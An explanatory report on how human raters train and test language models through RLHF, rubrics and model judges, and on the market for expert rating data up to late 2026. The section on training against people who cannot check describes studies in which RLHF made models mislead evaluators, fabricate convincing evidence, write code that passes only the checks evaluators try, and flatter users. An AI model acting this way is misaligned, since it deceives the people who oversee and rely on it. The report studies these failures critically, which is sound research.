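# From crowdworkers to specialists: how small pools of expert raters shape AI models

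## How people's judgements train and test language models

Companies that build large language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. Raters may compare two answers and pick the better one, score a single answer, correct it, write their own, or write the criteria that someone else will use for scoring. Developers turn these judgements into a training signal that changes how a model behaves, and into test scores for comparing models. Expert raters, such as physicians who grade medical advice, have training or professional experience in the task's subject, while generalist raters have no specialist knowledge of it. Developers get many of their raters through vendors, companies that recruit raters and sell their work.

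A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. It can then continue a text fluently, but its continuations are often poor answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training, began with George W. Bush and then drifted to an internet gambling act and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences. This further training is called post-training, and it uses raters' judgements.

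### One judgement, from choice to behaviour

The classic way to turn raters' judgements into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as a rule. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says the reaction is normal, then suggests one quick practice run and some rest. If a rater picks the second answer, the developer gets a preference label, which records the prompt, both answers and the choice. In this basic form, the label doesn't include the rater's reason, which may have been the answer's warmth, extra length or practical advice.

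The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the gap between two such numbers fixes the odds of one answer beating the other. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

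P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for one comparison

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model currently gives the warm answer 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that a rater picks the warm answer, and the rater's choice produces a loss of 0.37. Had the rater picked the blunt answer, the loss would have been 1.17 and the push on the two scores more than twice as strong. After tens of thousands of such corrections the reward model can predict, with moderate accuracy, what these raters would choose on prompts that none of them has seen.

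In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters take no part in this. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training that pushes it too far yields answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

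reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ]

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability the same model assigned before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to train InstructGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The language model then went through 256,000 rounds of writing an answer and receiving a score, nearly eight rounds for each prompt whose answers people had ranked.

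A single line in the raters' instructions can affect a model's behaviour across many topics. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the finished model hedged even on questions with plain answers. When asked what happens to a pumpkin if someone fires a cannonball straight at it, the model began its reply with the claim that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately. The researchers suspected that the reward model had picked up the raters' preference for cautious answers.

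Direct preference optimisation, a later variant from 2023, trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model, but it depends on raters just as much.

Both routes rest on the standard mathematical assumption, spelled out in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that each label is one random draw from a population whose members differ in taste. On this assumption, if 69 per cent of people would prefer the warm answer, a rater who picks the blunt one has made no mistake, and there is no true label to check the rater against. But the paper points out that a tired or unqualified rater may in effect choose at random. The draw also represents a population only if the raters came from it. And some questions do have wrong answers, so a rater who prefers the warmer of two replies about a drug dose may be choosing the dangerous one.

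### Rubrics, model judges and automatic checks

RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. People do not have to rate the individual answers, but they still have to supply the problems and make sure the solutions are right.

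Much professional work has no answer key, so a developer can score answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a rubric as specific to one prompt, with each criterion covering a distinct aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. A rubric for a question about painkillers might give points for asking about kidney disease and deduct them for recommending a dose above the safe limit. A model judge, a language model acting as the rater, then checks an answer against the criteria, and the developer combines the results into a reward.

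When answers are scored against a rubric, experts contribute before the answers are scored, by writing criteria, and never see most of the answers those criteria are applied to. They may not write the criteria either. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), strong language models wrote the rubrics, using reference answers in place of expert supervision, so the quality of a rubric depended on the quality of the reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what the particular question required.

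Model judges predate rubric-based training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but trained for harmlessness using a language model's judgements, based on a written list of principles. This removed raters from much of the process, but people still influenced it. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the people who choose fairly specific principles write some of their own preferences into them.

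The same division of labour appears in testing. *GDPval* (2025) is a test built from professional tasks, 220 of which are public. For those 220, experts from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and several unlabelled pieces of work, some by humans and some by models. They ranked the work and gave written reasons. One comparison took more than an hour on average. An automated grader agreed with these experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent at which the experts agreed with each other. It is also faster and cheaper, which makes such graders attractive. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the rubric, to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with an expert's. As a check, it compared the verdicts of three different model judges, and each pair agreed in between 72.3 and 77.2 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the models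 are consistent with each other, but it doesn't establish that a human expert would agree with any of them.

### Networks, pools and panels

Claims about how many people help train or test a model often confuse the sizes of three different groups. A vendor's talent network is everyone who has registered with it, only a minority of whom work on any given project. The project pool is the raters who contribute to one dataset or evaluation. The panel is the raters who judge one item, often one to three people.

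The numbers of people in a vendor's network, in a project pool and on the panel that rates each answer can move in opposite directions. A vendor could register a million people, assign thirty of them to a cardiology project and show each answer to two. Growth in the network would then reflect the supply of labour, but it would be almost no guide to whose habits the reward model learns, which depends on the project pool. The panel determines whether anyone could notice that a particular label is wrong.

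The number of people who judge each comparison varies a good deal, even in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. For InstructGPT, a single contractor labelled most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues gave cost as the reason, but conceded that multiple labels would have helped to find where contractors disagreed. Cost is a stronger reason when the raters are specialists. If one comparison takes a professional an hour, a second opinion means paying for another hour, so the number of people judging each comparison can shrink to one or two even as the network of raters grows.

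### The rater pools of 2022

The two best-known papers of 2022 don't support the idea that large crowds trained the early models and that the turn to experts narrowed the pool of raters.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates labelled text for sensitive content and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement and a writing score of 6, but their final choice was subjective. They kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few people who work full-time.

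The raters were generalists. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 37 per cent had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told them to skip items they lacked the expertise for. This rule was workable because most prompts asked for stories, brainstorming or answers to everyday questions.

Anthropic's pool was looser and, by one measure, more concentrated. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. When the researchers were choosing which workers to keep, roughly 20 had produced about 80 per cent of the data, though this may not hold for the finished datasets. (A separate 80 per cent figure in the paper is Mechanical Turk's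 share of the datasets, as against Upwork's.) The researchers reviewed these workers, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and used the results to decide whom to keep. The regular group grew to around 30, about half of them from Upwork, while a wider set of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly, mostly by trying to provoke harmful replies.

Here too, the person holding the conversation normally made the choice alone. Bai and colleagues did not screen workers for agreement. When they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, but the two figures measure different things, and OpenAI had selected its contractors partly for agreement.

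Whether a small pool of raters is a defect depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or hold a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public. Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first category, and its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On that view, forty well-briefed raters are enough. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne reads as treating them as evidence. That hope is harder to justify when 20 people wrote most of the data. For a factual question in medicine, however, a few qualified people may well be better evidence than a thousand unqualified ones. Neither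 InstructGPT's pool nor Anthropic's was a representative sample, so neither had authority in Coyne's sense.

Some evidence suggests that a small pool's preferences carry over to other people. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second set of raters who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the raters behind the training data with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent. But the second set of raters came from the same vendors as the first, so the results are much weaker evidence about the public than about similar contractors.

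Pools were already small in the crowdwork period, so the claim that influence over models has since narrowed needs evidence. A project with sixty physicians has more raters than InstructGPT had, even if the physicians come from a far smaller population. A fair comparison is between the pools of individual projects and accounts for how unevenly their members contribute. One measure is the effective number of raters, which is the number of equally active people who would give the same concentration of contributions. The comparison also has to cover more than the number of raters, because influence can become concentrated at any step between the rater and the model. A developer or vendor decides whom to hire. The raters choose between two answers, for example, or write a rubric for scoring answers they never see, and a reward model or model judge turns their work into reward. When raters disagree,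 someone settles the matter by a vote, an average or a senior reviewer's decision, but disagreement cannot show up when the panel is a single person.

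## Why generalist raters fail on hard tasks

When raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, they have to judge it by how it reads. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they reward fluency and confidence, mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier experiments in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreeable or long. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

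Training then amplifies this habit. Suppose a rater can check one comparison in ten and picks the more confident answer in the rest. When the confident answer is wrong, the rater still prefers it nine times in ten. A reward model that fits those labels scores the wrong answer about 2.2 points above the correct one, since σ(2.2) is roughly 0.9, and the language model learns to sound sure. Raters can also bias a model towards caution. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and their labels taught the model to hedge.

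### How far a web search gets a non-expert

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, gives some idea of how often a skilled non-expert can check a hard answer. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and tried to make them "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question and got 34 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. If everyone either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the non-experts knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the experts about 53 per cent.

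Answering a GPQA question is fairly close to a rater's task, because each question lists the correct answer alongside three wrong ones. A test that required people to produce their own answers might understate what raters can do, since recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one.

GPQA is no longer a useful measure of current models. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 per cent, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. The experts' 65 per cent is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score, because it comes from the full set, which includes questions that experts got wrong. A generalist grading a current model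 on the Diamond questions would be looking for a few errors among answers that are nearly all correct, with little ability to recognise them.

### Training against people who cannot check

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the people who judge its results. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when an evaluator was wrong. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 15 minutes of reading, so evaluators could consult the text but not read it all. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned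 more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in turn, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

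| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training in all three set-ups, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also kept to one line of argument, where the original sometimes switched from defending one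 answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass every test an evaluator thought of and still fail the dataset's fuller set. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

More raters per answer would not have helped. Suppose five evaluators judge each wrong answer independently, at the rates in the first row of the table, and the majority decides. Before training, the panel would approve 33 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 41 per cent for a single evaluator, because voting cancels errors that differ from person to person. After training, it would approve 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a single evaluator, because voting strengthens an error that most people share.

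How much of this carries over to ordinary RLHF is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model being trained saw a version cut to 482 tokens, which GPT-4o judged to lack the necessary information in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by being persuasive. They then switched to a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and made some smaller changes. With these changes, training with the chat-based reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. However, they reran only that set-up and did not repeat the human study.

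Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source, and that truncated inputs are common in popular training software. The first point is fair for generalists, since a rater who cannot follow a proof is much like a reward model without the story. But it does not justify withholding most of the story from the model being trained. The experiment is best read as showing that people can become worse judges when training rewards answers that nobody has checked. The size of the effect in a well-run system is unknown. Wen and colleagues also did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results don't show how much better specialists would have done.

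In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On one set of test questions, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions linking this kind of bias in the data to a change in the trained model's behaviour. In the best-known public case, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. But Chandna and colleagues caution that where this has happened in real products, the cause was feedback from users, which differs in important ways from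 the judgements of paid raters.

### What written instructions leave out

A developer might try to close the gap by giving generalists better guidance. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models on the same 200 conversations. In each, one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters scored 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or encouraged the other person to say more. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement and corrects for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

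The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts agreed well on qualities visible in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), and poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29). Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on qualities where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 qualities. For crowdworkers the correlation was 0.17, so how well experts agreed on a quality barely predicted whether crowdworkers would score it as the experts did.

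Kumar and colleagues offer two reasons why crowdworkers struggle. Crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines. And most people who try to write a comforting message produce a moderately empathic one, so they may not recognise a better one. Even so, three experts can agree and all be wrong. Several of the questions are about whether a reply would make someone feel understood, which that person can judge better than any rater.

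Even with a rubric, someone has to interpret the criteria. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They turned the participants' views into yes-or-no criteria for AI-generated images of six objects. The researcher who had run the workshops for an object and a colleague who had not worked with the participants each applied that object's rubric to 50 images.

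One criterion required a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, to have no "heavy embellishment". Workshop participants had accepted a decorated gold border but objected to ornament on the body of the saree. The colleague did not know this and rejected any embellishment. The two annotators agreed on this criterion for only 58 per cent of images. Another criterion required a blind person's guide cane to have "sections that are a white color". The colleague took the plural to mean at least two, but the rubric's designer would have accepted one.

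The final verdicts matched for 64 per cent of the cane images and for 100 per cent of the images of a Keralan racing boat. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because an image had to meet every criterion to pass and no image of the boat did. The two annotators could therefore disagree about the reasons and still reach the same verdict. Forty per cent of the cane images passed, so a misreading could change the result much more easily. This is a small exercise, with only one outside annotator per rubric, and the expertise is lived experience rather than a qualification. But anyone who writes a rubric remembers cases that the wording leaves out. Using a model as the judge did not solve the problem. GPT-4o, applying the rubric for a braille notetaker, accepted the arrangement of the dots in 66 per cent of images, while the rubric's designer accepted it in 10 per cent.

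### Mistakes and tastes

Generalists may disagree with experts because they have missed a fact or because they have different tastes. One test is whether the rater would change the verdict after learning what the expert knows. Someone who preferred the friendlier of two replies about a drug dose would presumably switch on learning that its dose was dangerous, but a reader who enjoys an ornate sentence may still enjoy it after a novelist calls it a cliché.

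A generalist rater's mistake can look like a preference. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, crowdworkers preferred literal translations, which are easy to rate, and ranked paraphrased human translations low. Professional translators recognized that the paraphrases were correct and ranked them above the output of every machine system. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports a similar pattern from earlier work in 11 languages, where crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made few corrections. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) recounts that the field's main annual evaluation later gave priority to professional translators.

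Differences in taste show up more clearly in literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 readers from leading graduate writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The readers judged pairs of passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors, one by a trained writer and one by a model, without being told which was which. When the model had worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of 0.13 to 1 of choosing the AI passage as the better written. The general readers leaned towards the AI passage, at 1.82 to 1. A developer who trained the model on the general readers' choices would have steered it towards prose that the trained readers disliked.

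The trained readers agreed with each other much more than the untrained readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality compared with 0.08. This could mean that they notice more, or that writing programmes teach people to like the same things. The trained readers had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own, but they may have favoured work by people with a similar education.

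Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked which passage was closer to the author's style, which is partly a test of how well the reader knows the author's work. Someone who has never read a novel by Han Kang cannot say whether a passage sounds like her. The general readers' choices on style were close to even, as we would expect if they didn't know the authors' work.

Whether the two groups disagreed depended on the texts. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the trained readers by 1.87 to 1 and the general readers by 5.42 to 1. The extra training removed quirks, such as a high density of clichés, that had put off the trained readers but had not bothered the general readers.

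If generalists are mistaken, a developer must either find people who can check the answer or make checking easier, for instance by giving raters more time or help from another model. If generalists have different tastes from experts, hiring experts replaces one group's preferences with those of a much smaller group. That may be right for a tool aimed at novelists, but the experts' credentials alone don't justify it.

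### What generalists judge well

Most users of a general chatbot are not specialists in what they ask about, so a generalist is closer to them than a specialist is when judging whether an explanation is clear or its tone bearable. A cardiologist who reads an explanation of a heart condition already understands it, and may not notice a missing step that would confuse a patient. In Coyne's terms, raters here provide evidence about users, and expertise can make that evidence worse. It is harder to rely on generalists to judge usefulness, because usefulness depends partly on whether the answer is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, the model that received high ratings had become more misleading.

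Even specialists missed about a third of the GPQA questions in their own subjects. According to *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, the test's non-experts were doctoral candidates in other fields, and they scored nine points above chance even with half an hour on the web. A developer that hires raters for their doctorates without matching their subjects to the task may be paying expert rates for a generalist's judgement.

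## The market for expert data

A developer that needs forty tax accountants for a month is unlikely to have any on staff, so it pays a vendor to find them, test them and manage their work. At the end of 2026, the biggest buyers are the companies that build the largest models, and half a dozen vendors compete to supply them.

### The vendors at the end of 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023 as a hiring platform, has grown especially fast. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), its chief executive announced on 10 November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025.

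The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) provides the best evidence on where Mercor's money comes from. According to the company's financial documents, gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

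Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the raters' share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would be roughly $410 million in those six months.

Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. If five million people had shared the $410 million equally, each would have earned about $82 in half a year. Mercor pays roughly 30,000 contractors on a given day, about one in 170 of the people in its network. If that number held throughout the first half of 2026, the average was about $75 per person per day. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms like Mercor recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, $75 covers 45 minutes of work. Either most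 of these contractors work only a little each day or many earn far less than the advertised rates.

The other large vendors are also private companies, so most figures for them come from interviews, estimates or unnamed sources.

| Vendor | Latest revenue figure | Size of network or workforce | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion annualised, June 2026 | Over 5 million in network, November 2026 | $100 or more for some professionals, November 2026 |
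| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | Over 1 million workers, August 2026 | $25–50 for generalists, $75–150 for specialists, August 2026 |
| Handshake | About $1 billion annualised from AI training, August 2026 | 3 million people with advanced degrees and 500,000 with PhDs, 2025 | Up to $200, 2025 |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion in 2025 | Thousands of contractors, July 2025 | Not known |
| micro1 | $500 million annualised, August 2026 | Not known | $40–120 for one business role, December 2026 |
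| Turing | About $300 million annualised, 2026 | Over 3 million developers, 2026 | Not known |

An annualised figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates the past year's revenue of a company that is growing quickly. The figures for Turing, micro1, and Surge's workforce and pay come from Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. It puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. The 2025 figure is less reliable because it comes from a short profile, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). The micro1 rate comes from a single advertisement on the job board AITraining.jobs for someone to judge AI-written sales proposals and marketing campaigns.

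Surge pays specialists three times as much per hour as generalists, at both the bottom and the top of its pay range. A developer could therefore get three generalists' opinions on an answer for the price of one doctor's.

Handshake, once a job site for students and recent graduates, turned its membership into a rater network within about a year. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reported in April 2026 that the annualised gross revenue of Handshake's AI business was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and $5–10 million a year earlier. At the end of August, its chief executive, Garrett Lord, still put the figure at about $1 billion but said he could see it reaching $2 billion. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks, explains that experts receive 60 to 70 per cent of this revenue,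 which leaves Handshake around $300 million. Asplund's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* independently estimated the whole company's revenue after contractor pay at about $450 million. The old recruiting business would account for some $150 million of that, which also leaves about $300 million for the AI business.

As with Mercor, the size of Lord's network doesn't show how many people actually rate answers. Lenny's Newsletter introduced him in 2025 by describing 500,000 PhDs and 3 million holders of advanced degrees "creating training data". Those figures count everyone in the talent network, and presumably only a small fraction of them have ever rated an answer.

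### From Meta's stake in Scale to the Mercor breach

Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, was one of the largest vendors until June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. Scale's other customers then had to decide whether to keep sharing their training plans with a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

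OpenAI was among those that left, but it was already winding the relationship down because it wanted more specialised data for its more advanced models, according to a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). By that account, the Meta deal sped up a change that the need for experts had already started.

Accounts differ on how many other customers left. Contrary Research reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI also ended their contracts. Scale's finance chief said in CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that the company was "still in business with all our customers", although OpenAI, Google and xAI no longer appeared on the customer list on its website. Both could be true if some customers kept a small amount of work with Scale. In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees and stopped working with 500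 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025).

Scale's revenue still rose, from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). But Wang's successor, Jason Droege, shifted investment from data labelling to building AI applications for companies and governments, so total revenue is a poor measure of how much rating work Scale still sells. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale also depends heavily on Meta, its part-owner, which has pledged to make yearly purchases through 2030 equal to nearly half of Scale's sales, according to a Forbes estimate cited by the job site Simplify.

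Rivals picked up the customers that left Scale. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that work leaving Scale may explain part of the increase.

Generalists lost jobs, and reportedly pay, in the same months. In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, dismissed about 500 generalist "tutors", its term for in-house raters, and said it would hire many more specialists. About a month later, Mercor contractors wrote online that pay for generalist work had been cut by roughly 35 per cent. Confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details, so the size of the cut is uncertain. One possible explanation is that models had become good enough to produce or grade the simpler data themselves. Another is that a vendor with many applicants can cut pay because people will accept less,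 and an outsider could not tell the two causes apart.

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets at Risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended all its work with the company indefinitely and that other major developers were reconsidering theirs. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web (2026). As of late July, Meta had not resumed its work with Mercor.

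The breach exposed personal data, and developers also worried about their training methods. Mercor works for several of them at once, and its files may have shown how each one selects data, instructs raters and plans its training. A competitor could learn more from those methods than from a stolen dataset. It isn't publicly known how much of this information the attackers took.

Mercor kept growing despite the breach and the loss of Meta, and its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. By July it was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive had invested in Deeptune before the purchase.

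### A few buyers and a few vendors

By a rough calculation, revenue among the six vendors in the table is about as concentrated as it would be among four or five vendors of equal size. Their latest revenue figures add up to about $6.2 billion. Squaring each vendor's share of that total, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result gives 4.6. This applies the idea of the effective number of raters to firms. The true figure for expert data could be higher or lower, because the revenue figures come from different years and Scale's includes software. The calculation also leaves out smaller vendors and raters whom developers employ directly.

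The market also has few large buyers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Contrary Research points out that most of Surge's customers also buy from its rivals, so they can easily move work, which gives developers considerable power over vendors. A vendor that disagrees with a developer's instructions on how cautious medical answers should be, for example, has little reason to object if the developer can place its next order elsewhere. The developer's own staff may therefore have more influence than the vendor over which answers raters favor, as OpenAI's researchers did with InstructGPT.

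Vendors still write advertisements, set entry tests and choose which applicants to trust with difficult work, and these decisions can affect many models at once. If a vendor's test for lawyers favours people trained in American corporate law, every developer that buys legal data from that vendor may get data with the same slant. Foody presents this sharing as a strength, since AI developers and other corporate customers draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". Sharing these probably does spread good practice, but it would pass on mistakes as easily.

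The number of vendors is a poor guide to the number of independent judgements, because one vendor could assign different people to each developer and six vendors could hire the same few specialists. A mathematician in a narrow branch of geometry can register with all six, and if only a few hundred people can check proofs in that branch, competition between vendors will mostly raise their pay. Revenue figures cannot be used to tell these cases apart because they do not show who worked on each project or how much.

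### Selling both the training data and the test

Several vendors publish benchmarks, tests that rank models, and also sell data for improving those models. Mercor's website lists its APEX benchmarks beside "off-the-shelf data", ready-made datasets that any customer can buy. In August 2026 Surge had eight public benchmarks and combined them into a single score, the Tuesday Work Index. Its founder, Edwin Chen, has criticised Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, for rewarding attractive formatting and emojis over accuracy. His criticism fits the evidence that people who cannot check an answer judge it by how it reads, but his company sells an alternative to public voting.

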